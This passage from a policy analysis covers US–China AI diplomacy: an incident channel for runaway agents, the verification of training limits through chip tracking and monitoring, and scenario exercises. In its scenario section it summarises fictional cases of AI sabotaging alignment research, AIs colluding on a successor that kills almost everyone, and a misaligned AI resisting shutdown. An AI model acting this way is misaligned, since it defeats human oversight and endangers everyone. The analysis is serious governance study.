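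According to China's text, the two armed forces will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The countries could therefore have a civilian line for AI incidents and a military line for crises. If an AI agent from an American laboratory entered a Chinese air defence network, officials would have to quickly choose which line to use, unless the governments had already agreed on one.

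Placing the dialogue within the trade talks may help the two governments negotiate the channel. Bessent and He Lifeng meet often and have direct access to their presidents, and neither government has much reason to walk out while both want to preserve the trade truce. However, the trade talks may be a poor place to run the channel. A collapse of the truce could interrupt the AI talks as well, and finance officials are not an obvious choice to answer a call in the middle of the night about an intrusion into a power grid.

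In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November, Bessent described the channel as a direct line for prompt warnings, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected an exchange on testing methods, but China's public summary did not mention one.

According to EconoTimes, each side would warn the other about incidents involving its own models. That covers an agent that escapes from a laboratory in the country where it was built. It is less clear who should give the warning if a company in a third country loses control of a Chinese model with published weights, or if the agents involved belong to a Chinese customer but run on an American model.

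### Triggers, staff and company reporting

Experts disagree about how serious an incident should be before one government tells the other. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

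Triolo's trigger would cover breaches like those at Hugging Face and Medicare if they happened in the United States or China. Chan's probably would not cover the Medicare breach, since OpenAI found no sign that the model had reached patients' records. A high threshold spares both governments many embarrassing calls, but the channel might then get its first real use during a disaster. Frequent minor notices seem worth the trouble, judging by the nuclear risk reduction centres, because they give staff practice and let each side learn how honest the other's reports are. In the worked example, Beijing can estimate R only if it has received enough warnings to compare with what it later found out.

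Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has little reason to announce its own attack, but it could use the channel to deny one or to warn that criminals had obtained a dangerous system. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, who asks whether an incident could also mean a stolen model or a market crash. A channel that covered all of these would need several kinds of expertise, and messages about an urgent intrusion could be overlooked among complaints about theft.

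Wu also asks who would staff each end of the channel. Triolo thinks the work needs dedicated technical staff, perhaps within the existing AI safety institutions or a new regulator, who could judge quickly whether the other side's evidence was consistent with an accident. Sisson adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. Those two tasks call for different people, so the staff would need clear rules about when to alert a president. As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes.

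EconoTimes also cites a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article by the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who writes that the two countries lack shared criteria for notifying each other and a common understanding of how to respond. He considers a hotline a step in the right direction. But he writes that if American or Chinese AI agents entered the other country's sensitive infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

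Neither government can report what its companies have not told it. Triolo therefore thinks both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal rule. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, generally gives large developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fifteen days is far too long for the prompt warning that Bessent described, and the reports go to the state rather than the federal government.

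Companies may also hesitate to report. A laboratory that admits losing control of its agents risks lawsuits, regulation and lost customers, and it might strongly object if Washington passed the details to China, where its competitors are. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how the two governments protect sensitive information. Chan suggests that they start with limited technical details that reveal little. The evidence that would best prove an incident was accidental, such as full records of the agents' actions, may be what a company most wants to keep private. One solution is to agree beforehand on a minimum set of facts to share, such as the time of the incident, the systems affected and whether the agents are still running.

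Some Chinese commentary goes further than either official text. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, sets out what the November session might cover, citing people close to the Chinese negotiators. It calls for the two sides to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and then on which incidents they must report, how fast, with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told the account that California could try out arrangements first if Washington moved slowly.

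Penalties for failing to report would make the channel more demanding than most hotlines. They could also backfire, because a government that expects punishment for a late report may hide the incident instead, especially if a company was slow to inform it. The government would have less reason to hide the incident if the rules excused delays as long as it reported within a day of finding out.

### The session due in November

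NDTV reported a general pledge of more AI cooperation after the Shenzhen summit, but the pledge did not set a threshold for using the incident channel or name anyone to run it. UDN reported that the two governments had confirmed 27 November for the next session of the dialogue, a separate event, and that their teams had held several rounds of preparation, online and in person, on the agenda and participants.

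Three days before that date, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as scheduled for November. In the article, Gilad Abiri argued that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. It is still unclear whether the session went ahead or settled anything about the channel.

Sisson did not expect a breakthrough, and Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Experts told VOA that even an initial exchange of information about recent incidents would show that both governments were serious. If American officials told Chinese officials how long it took OpenAI to recognise its own agents, Beijing would also have a better idea of how long to wait for an answer next time.

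## Can rivals agree to limit dangerous AI development?

A warning helps only after something has gone wrong, so preventing a loss of control might require the United States and China to agree on how developers test their systems or how powerful those systems may become. Three Cold War treaties show that enemies can sometimes make and keep such agreements, despite sceptics' doubts. The treaties differed in how much each side had to let the other see.

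### What three nuclear treaties required

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections would help because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt a government would accept. The two sides never agreed on a number. That August they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests only in the air, in space and in the sea, where each country could detect violations with its own equipment. Underground tests were still allowed, and both countries then carried out more tests than they had before the treaty, all underground.

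The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty less than ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. The crisis had frightened both governments into easing tensions slightly, but they were still enemies in an arms race.

SALT I, signed in May 1972, limited missile launchers and missile defences. Each side used satellites to count the other's silos and submarines, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The agreement probably depended less on improving US–Soviet relations than on the two arsenals being roughly equal and launchers being easy to count. Two weeks before President Nixon arrived in Moscow to sign, he had ordered the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried. SALT I did not limit warheads, and their number kept rising.

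US–Soviet relations had clearly improved before the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles. Soviet negotiators had walked out in 1983, and a deal became possible only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power and accepted foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) also credits new ways of verifying missiles. The inspections ended in 2001, and in 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied.

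Three cases are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that rivals can agree early to limits they can verify without on-site inspections, and that inspections have to wait until relations improve. The Biological Weapons Convention shows the danger of an agreement without any verification. Daley adds that an AI race may lack the parity that some nuclear agreements depended on.

### How much trust a limit on AI would need

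A government will keep to a limit if it is confident enough that its rival will too, and it needs less confidence when monitoring is good. The payoffs from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument against racing illustrate this. Suppose monitoring catches a cheat with probability d, early enough for the other side to resume racing, so that both get the payoff for a race.

With their final payoffs (5 each for joint restraint, 1 each for a race, and 3 against 0 if only one side races), a government should comply if it thinks the chance that its rival will comply is above

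(1 − d) / (3 + d)

With the payoffs of those who favour racing (3, 2, and 4 against 0), the chance has to be above

2 × (1 − d)

| Cheats caught in time | Trust needed if joint restraint beats racing alone | Trust needed if racing alone beats joint restraint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | No amount is enough |
| 50% | 14% | 100% |
| 80% | 5% | 40% |
| 95% | 1% | 10% |

The middle column corresponds to what Roussel and colleagues call Trust. Monitoring matters most in the right-hand column, where it creates an option that trust alone could not.

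Catching a cheat "in time" is demanding. Daley points out that if the other side discovers a forbidden training run after the developer has finished and copied the model, it learns of the violation too late to prevent it.

An agreement on misalignment has one advantage over a nuclear treaty, because a country that secretly built a superintelligence might lose control of it, whereas it could expect to control extra missiles. Fear of losing control should discourage some cheating even where monitoring is poor, but it will not discourage a government that thinks its own engineers have solved misalignment.

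### From warnings to a moratorium

Rivals could cooperate in several ways, and the more ambitious ones require each side to reveal more:

| Form of cooperation | What each side reveals | What cheating would gain | How the other side could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared warnings | That one of its systems has failed | Less embarrassment, or cover for an attack | Compare the warning with traces in its own networks |
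| Shared test methods | How it looks for dangerous abilities | The rival's best tests in return for weak ones | Try the tests on models it can already use |
| Common safety standards | Test results and company procedures | Time and money saved on safety | Audit developers and check which model they tested |
| Limits on training | Where its chips are and what they are doing | A more capable model than the rival's | Count chips and monitor data centres |
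| Moratorium | The same, plus what its researchers are working on | Possibly a decisive lead | Also interview staff and protect whistleblowers |

Daley describes a kind of warning more demanding than an incident channel. Each country would declare large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them, but neither would have to slow down. He thinks this could appeal to governments that fear surprise and doubt that a lead would last. A leading country that expected a decisive advantage would have no reason to join.

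Sharing test methods requires little trust, because a government that gets weak tests from its rival can still use its own. But the tests can be sensitive. Harack (2026) notes in *AI Verification* that a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may contain some of that knowledge, and that a developer that sees the questions can train its model to pass.

Common standards would have more effect on how companies behave. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty requiring audits for any AI development above a set amount of computing. The audits would cover the model and the developer's security and management, and a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee them. A developer could cheat by submitting a safer model than the one it uses. Secure areas inside some chips could help confirm that the two models are the same, but a flawed test can still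 pass an unsafe model, and the science of testing is young.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI, is the fullest plan for a moratorium. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The ban would cover models like DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times the limit to train. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. The agreement would also restrict research on better algorithms, because these let developers do more with the same chips. A council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement, and the halt might last for decades.

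Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up the American lead and many benefits of AI, risk leaking secrets, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also say the political will for it does not exist. Their case depends on the belief that developers are not on track to solve alignment in time. A reader who thinks alignment is likely to succeed would probably find the drawbacks too great and prefer common standards.

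### Finding the chips

Most plans to verify limits on training begin with chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think inspectors could start immediately by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Tracking new chips should also be feasible, because their production has several bottlenecks. Besides TSMC, which manufactures the chips, three companies make the memory they need, and one company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns.

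Chips already sold are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. Hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies could probably do better.

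Satellites can reliably spot data centres, mostly by their cooling equipment, if the centres draw more than about 10 megawatts, which is enough for some 10,000 H100s. Satellite images can also expose false claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates with company announcements and found inconsistencies.

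This would be enough to police a limit that only giant data centres could break, but not MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ calculations. If each H100 performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, about half its rated speed, 10,000 of them would reach that limit in just over two days. A thousand would take a little over three weeks, in a building that satellites might well miss. The 16 chips that MIRI would leave unmonitored would need about four years.

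Better algorithms make hidden chips a bigger problem, because a dangerous model will need fewer chips each year. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other parts of verification do. If governments can track every new chip, they need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement starts. That is a reason to begin tracking early, since each year without it adds more chips to find later.

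More exotic hiding places for data centers seem less worrying. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could put the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips under the sea, but only at great cost, and that satellites could probably spot the construction.

### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors who have found a data centre still need to know whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Power readings could help because different tasks use electricity in different patterns, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that the readings alone would catch a state that tried to disguise the pattern. They would be more useful for checking a site's total computing. If the declared work accounts for only 70% of the computing that the site's electricity use implies, inspectors can ask about the rest.

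Restricting the connections between chips may work better. Chips training a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while answering questions in text requires sending very little. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting a group of 128 chips communicate freely but giving the group a very slow link to the outside. The group could still serve customers but could not efficiently join a larger training run. Inspectors could enforce the limit without reading any code.

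Mechanisms built into chips could eventually reveal more. A chip could show roughly where it is by how quickly it answers signals from servers around the world, or it could keep a record of its work. But its owner might fake the location by extracting the secret key the chip uses to identify itself. Harack and colleagues add that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so Beijing could not be sure that an American chip had no hidden spying device. New features would also take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips.

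For these reasons, Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about separate devices that inspectors attach to a data centre's network. Both governments could examine these devices or build them together in older factories, possibly within months. When a developer's chips exchanged data, the devices would record a short code that identifies the data without revealing it. The developer would later bring the data to a neutral data centre controlled by both countries, where the code would prove that the data was the original. A program approved by both governments would then check the data against the rules, and only the result would leave the building.

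Parts of the technology for verifying such an agreement already work. Harack describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran tests on private data without revealing it to one another. But he warns that companies designed today's secure chips for commercial use, and that it would be unwise to rely on them against American or Chinese intelligence agencies.

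Human sources can reveal violations that technical monitoring misses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical, and the others are whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. The human layers need little preparation, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

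Some invented numbers illustrate how much the layers available today could help. If each of the three human layers has a 30% chance of catching a cheat in time, together they have about a 66% chance. With the payoffs used earlier, governments would then need about 9% trust if they preferred joint restraint to racing alone, and 69% if they preferred racing alone. Adding three technical layers that each catch half of cheats would raise the combined chance to 96% and lower the trust needed in the second case to 9%. The real gain would be smaller because the layers can fail together. For example, a state that frightens its engineers into lying to inspectors will also frighten potential whistleblowers.

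Researchers seem to disagree about how soon such an agreement could work. Harack and colleagues say that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Scher and colleagues at MIRI think their moratorium would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now. They differ mostly over how much access inspectors would have. The MIRI plan gives inspectors continuous access to the chips and switches off any they cannot check, whereas Harack and colleagues assume that armies and spy agencies will use the same technology for secret work and will not tolerate such access. Governments that were frightened enough could therefore start now with intrusive inspections, while those that were only moderately worried would have to wait for better verification devices.

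Verification looks much less promising for weapons. Harack and colleagues rate the prospects for checking compliance with rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and still "limited" after five years. Those ratings are discouraging for any attempt to turn the Shenzhen understanding on human control into a treaty.

### What the talks have produced

The Geneva meeting of May 2024 produced no agreement on limiting dangerous AI development. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), citing four people who attended, reports that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits "as being a trap".

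Six months later, Biden and Xi reached an understanding in Lima on nuclear decisions, which in Sullivan's view showed that the two countries could agree on something about AI. The incoming Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. As late as May, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, saw almost no support among US policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. The first session of the new dialogue took place four months later, so alarm over Mythos seems to have changed minds faster than years of argument had. But Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, said the September summit's limited results may be close to the most that current relations allow, according to VOA.

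Scientists meeting unofficially have agreed on more than their governments have. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists from China and the West, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines for AI development, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. In Venice that September, they called for emergency preparations and research on verification. These statements show that experts on both sides can agree about the danger, but they are not binding, and the scientists who attend are probably more worried than the officials who would have to negotiate.

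Technical groups can help prepare for a treaty. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later adopted many of its ideas. AI experts would have to work much faster and without the established arms-control institutions that supported the earlier group.

### Safety research that rivals can share

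The risks of joint safety research vary by subject. Bucknall and colleagues concluded that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable. A device that records network traffic, for example, does not make anyone's model more capable, and each side has a reason to involve the other, because neither would trust a device its rival had designed alone.

Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to share. Two governments could safely compare how they run a test, how they detect a model that hides its abilities, and what result should stop a release. They would have more reason to withhold test questions that explain how to make a pathogen or break into a power grid. Techniques that make models more obedient are even harder to share because they have military uses. Governments may share them only if they worry more about a rival's AI causing an accident than about the rival having more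 obedient AI.

### Leaks and delay

Critics of talks with China worry that inspectors will learn more than they need to. An inspector who checks whether a training run stayed below a limit might also learn how quickly a country can assemble computing power, or which sites do military work. Daley thinks AI aggravates this problem, because better analysis can extract secrets from data that looked harmless when a government shared it. Governments that fear leaks restrict access, which leaves doubt about whether the other side is complying. That doubt gives opponents at home a reason to demand more intrusive checks, which revives the fear of leaks.

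The neutral data centre is the best technical answer to the objection, but nobody has shown that it would withstand a determined state. Daley recommends deciding in advance what each check may reveal, testing how much it leaks, and letting the inspected country audit what inspectors keep. He expects this to slow the cycle but not end it. Governments can also keep civilian AI away from military sites, so that inspectors have less to discover. The objection hardly applies to warnings or basic test methods, which reveal much less than inspections do.

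The other complaint is that Beijing uses talks to gain time or concessions. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the US State Department and attended the Geneva talks, doubts Chinese claims that the country has little interest in AGI. He thinks China is behind because it lacks computing power. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing pleads that it is behind and wins easier terms. It cites China's entry into the World Trade Organization and its cybersecurity negotiations with the Obama administration.

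That history is a good reason for Washington to refuse concessions in return for promises it cannot check, but a weaker reason to refuse to talk. Talks delay only a country that slows down while they continue. American companies kept building through the Geneva meeting and both of this year's autumn summits, and their pauses had other causes. Delay could also favour Washington, which might prolong negotiations while its chip controls took effect. Beijing suspects a trap too, and the same limit could confirm both countries' suspicions. A cap on training would prevent American companies from using their advantage in computing power and Chinese companies from building the models they hope will let them catch up.

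The two governments could prepare for verification without settling that dispute. The Institute for Progress recommends that Washington use its dialogue with Beijing to draft joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. Testing a network device together would not oblige either country to train smaller models, and neither could use the work to delay the other. It would also let them start verifying a limit sooner if an accident later persuaded both that they needed one.

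## What scenario exercises and forecasts show

No two states have yet raced all the way to superintelligence, so researchers have to imagine how such a race might go. Some write scenarios, or detailed stories about the future, some run exercises in which people play governments and companies, and some estimate the probability of particular events. Any of these methods could help show whether hostility between Washington and Beijing makes an AI catastrophe more likely, if researchers varied relations between the two and kept everything else the same. The best-known examples don't do this, though some come closer than others.

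### The theft and the two-month lead in *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) in April 2025. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. It draws on trends in AI, comments from over 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises.

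In the story, export controls leave China with about 12% of the world's AI computing power by mid-2026, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. China's leader starts to nationalise AI research and concentrates chips at a guarded site beside a nuclear power plant. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, a model that has tripled the speed of OpenBrain's work on algorithms. They use an insider's credentials to copy about 4% of the model from each of 25 servers, finishing in under two hours.

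The American president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has already cut its main site off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan. The cyberattacks resemble the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect, but in this scenario they fail to deter China and at first hardly slow it.

DeepCent has too few chips to make full use of what it stole, so the United States keeps its lead. By August that lead is two months, but OpenBrain's systems now improve algorithms at 25 times the normal speed, making it equivalent to about four years of ordinary progress. The Pentagon draws up plans to attack Chinese data centres, Chinese hawks call for action against Taiwan, and American diplomats ignore Beijing's overtures about a treaty.

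In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's safety team finds worrying but inconclusive evidence in September that the company's newest model, Agent-4, is secretly sabotaging alignment research. After a whistleblower tells the press, a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using the model. The main argument for continuing is that a pause could give China the lead. AI 2027's summary adds that the committee members stand to lose a lot of power if they slow down, so fear of China is not their only motive.

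### How each ending treats China

From this point the story has two versions, one in which the committee votes 6–4 to carry on and one in which it votes 6–4 to slow down.

| Period | If OpenBrain carries on | If OpenBrain slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2027 | China offers large concessions for a pause, and the president refuses | Diplomats discuss limits, but neither government will give way |
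| 2028 | Each country's AI persuades its armed forces to build new weapons | The American AI pulls ahead, and the two AIs negotiate a treaty |
| 2029 | The AIs agree on a joint successor that secretly serves neither country | The treaty holds, and AI transforms the economy |
| About 2030 | The successor kills almost everyone | AI systems help to overthrow the Chinese Communist Party |

In the race ending of AI 2027, China's leader wants a pause partly because his experts have convinced him that AI might be misaligned. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" In the slowdown ending, engineers think that both sides could verify a deal, but neither government trusts the result or wants to look weak. Human diplomats therefore fail in both endings, and a treaty comes only after AI systems have taken over most of the bargaining.

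The two governments are about equally hostile to each other in both endings. Comparing the endings therefore shows the predicted effect of slowing down after a warning, but almost nothing about the effect of tension. A better comparison would include a third version in which the president accepts the Chinese offer in late 2027 and everything else stays the same.

The slowdown ending is more relevant to the case for an American lead. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, replaces it with a weaker model whose reasoning people can read, and loses its two-month advantage. It recovers because the president forces five other American companies to stop their most advanced work and sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power rises from 20% to 50%, about five times China's. In this story, having more chips lets the United States be careful, and matters much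 more than how many months ahead it is.

DeepCent suspects that its own AI is misaligned too, but it thinks slowing down would put it further behind, so it settles for a quick fix that doesn't work. Stafford and colleagues' race model predicts that a capable and hostile follower would take this kind of gamble, but this example is fictional, so it isn't independent support for the model.

Either ending would do little to reassure Chinese officials. In one, everyone dies after the United States rejects a Chinese offer. In the other, humanity survives, but China's AI betrays its government and the United States dominates the world afterwards. Officials could read both as reasons to build China's own AI faster. A Chinese technology site summarised the scenario within a day of its release but left out the parts about China, so some of its readers may never have seen them.

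### What has happened since

The scenario's detail makes it useful for planning but unlikely to come true as written. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, acknowledged this trade-off on the AI research podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). For example, if the scenario depended on eight major events, each 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance of all eight happening would be about 17%.

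AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that rate, the AI 2027 scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the project moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

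AI 2027 also projected that OpenBrain would be three to nine months ahead of its American competitors. Its forecasters now put the gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. The smaller gap supports the view that companies drive much of the race.

The grading could not test the China storyline, which begins in mid-2026. The predicted six-month lag was close to the average of about seven months that Epoch AI has measured. However, Beijing has not nationalised AI research, and in September 2026 it agreed with Washington on an incident channel that does not appear in the scenario. It is a little early to say that the nationalisation prediction has failed. The scenario placed these events about 15 months after publication, and at 65% of the predicted pace they would arrive after 23 months, around March 2027. A government could also nationalise an industry earlier or not at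 all, because political decisions need not keep pace with technology.

The scenario may also influence the events it tries to predict. Introducing an 80,000 Hours interview about the group's later work, Rodriguez and Cox note that millions of people have read the scenario, including US Vice President JD Vance. Officials who read it could become more willing to talk to Beijing or more afraid of losing to it.

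### A scenario in which the rivals agree

In July 2026 the same group, AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a story with a very different view of China. In it, Washington and Beijing together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They agree on a verified ban on runaway self-improvement by AI and spend the decade working on alignment and spreading the technology's benefits. *AI 2040* describes this scenario as "a recommendation, not a prediction".

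*AI 2040* is a useful test of whether the terms of such a deal are consistent with one another, but it assumes that the two governments agree to them. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the scenario avoids the hardest part of the bargaining. In the scenario, China gets access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. Those terms would attract Beijing, but Washington is most likely to reject them. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American advantage as containment.

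*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* lists seven obstacles that could make the plan fail, including the collapse of the first treaty and slow progress on verification. The plan itself gives a secret project less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and moving fast enough to win, and concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project site objects that Beijing could still gain from signing and cheating, since the treaty would slow American companies even if the secret project failed.

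The objection is a good one, but its strength depends on how China would fare without a deal. If China expects to fall further behind in an open race, it gains from a deal that slows the United States, whether or not it cheats. It therefore has a reason to sign and then to avoid being caught cheating, since discovery would restart a race it expects to lose.

Two other scenario projects mainly vary conditions other than US–China relations. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, published by AI Futures Project in January 2026, starts from *AI 2027* and changes two main assumptions, one of which is that the misaligned AI fights back when people try to shut it down. This moves towards a controlled comparison, although the paper also makes alignment slightly easier and alters some smaller details. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the Brussels-based Centre for Future Generations,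 builds five scenarios around how fast AI improves and whether one developer or many control it.

### Exercises with human players

Unlike characters in a written story, players in an exercise can surprise the people who designed it. In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, teams play governments, including those of the United States and China, and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. It grew out of a role-play game that *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) described after it had been run at 30 events. Its designers hoped to educate players and identify important decisions, and did not claim to measure how likely any outcome was.

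Facilitators of Intelligence Rising reviewed 43 games played over four years. They reported that races tended to be destabilising, that corporate and national interests were hard to reconcile, and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. This only modestly supports the case for calmer relations. The game is about an AI race, the facilitators were interpreting games they had run themselves, and they did not compare matched groups that started from friendly and hostile relations. If a game's rules make rushed systems more likely to fail, players will learn that rushing is dangerous whether or not the rules are realistic.

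RAND has run the largest set of exercises. In its "Day After AGI" format, players face a crisis that also marks a step towards a world transformed by AI. A simulated national security adviser leads them in working out how the US government should respond. Rich Girven, of RAND, counted 52 two-hour sessions of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 players a session. The players include policymakers, researchers, technologists and people from industry. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

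Individual scenarios have had far fewer runs. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four. So few runs can easily miss a common reaction. If each group had a 30% chance of recommending retaliation, there would still be about a one in four chance that none of four groups recommended it.

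RAND uses the games mainly to find gaps in American preparations. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), written after a 2026 exercise, proposes better monitoring of how AI capabilities spread, earlier warning of biological threats, and more intelligence and counterintelligence work. Officials may find such proposals more useful than a probability estimate. But a game whose players all advise Washington cannot show how Beijing would respond, because the designers have to decide Beijing's next move.

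If American or European players make up the Chinese team in a game, their decisions reflect what Westerners expect of Beijing. Those expectations may be the misperceptions that a good exercise should uncover. Chinese participants would help, especially people who have worked in government, but they might hesitate to depart from official positions in front of foreigners. It would be better to have a Chinese institute run some of the games in Chinese and compare the results.

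A Taiwan wargame came closer to a controlled experiment because the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran it 24 times for a report published in January 2023, changing assumptions such as whether American forces could fight from bases in Japan. In most runs, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated a Chinese invasion but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. When Taiwan fought alone, China won. Comparing the runs shows which assumptions affect the course of a war, but not whether calmer relations would prevent one, because every game began with an invasion.

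Players also know that no one will die, so they may gamble more freely than a president would. Or they may behave more cautiously because colleagues are watching. People who volunteer for a game about dangerous AI have probably thought more about misalignment than most officials have, which could make cooperation look easier than it is.

### Probabilities for Taiwan and an AI agreement

Clare's forecast of about a one-in-three chance of a great-power war before 2050 covers several countries and doesn't specify a cause. Forecasts about Taiwan are narrower, but they often address different questions. In March 2026 American agencies assessed China's plans for 2027, while in October officials called an invasion before 2028 unlikely. Neither assessment came with a published probability. Official standards for US intelligence reports define "unlikely" as a 20% to 45% chance, though officials speaking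 to journalists may use the word more loosely.

In an Atlantic Council survey of experts published in February 2025, 65% of respondents agreed that China would try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, up from 50% a year earlier. This figure is the share of experts who agreed, not the probability of an attack. If every expert thought an attack 55% likely, all of them might agree with the statement. The question also leaves out a blockade, which could stop chip exports without an invasion. The survey took place before the summits of 2026, so it is a poor guide to what experts think now.

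Friedman reports that *AI 2040* gives its own plan for an AI agreement a 3–15% chance of happening, and puts the chance that the deal fails or is seriously damaged within ten years at about 48%. If the 48% applies once the governments have made the deal, the chance that the plan happens and then lasts ten years without serious damage is between about 1.6% and 7.8%. These odds are for one very ambitious agreement. A modest one is much more likely, and the incident channel already counts if "agreement" means any joint commitment on AI.

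None of these forecasts compares the risk under calm US–China relations with the risk under tense ones. Delaney's estimates for deterrence by sabotage are conditional on what China expects American superintelligence to do, not on the state of relations. To measure the effect of relations, a forecaster would need to estimate the probability of the same event, such as a loss of control by 2035, under both calm and tense relations. The difference would be a rough version of Ord's measure of a risk factor.

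Even then, diplomacy might not cause the difference. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Fast progress brings an 80% chance of tense relations and a 10% chance of catastrophe. Slow progress brings a 20% chance of tense relations and a 2% chance of catastrophe. In this example, relations have no effect on the danger. A perfectly accurate forecaster would still give an 8.4% chance of catastrophe if relations are tense and only 3.6% if they are calm, because tension is a sign that progress is fast.

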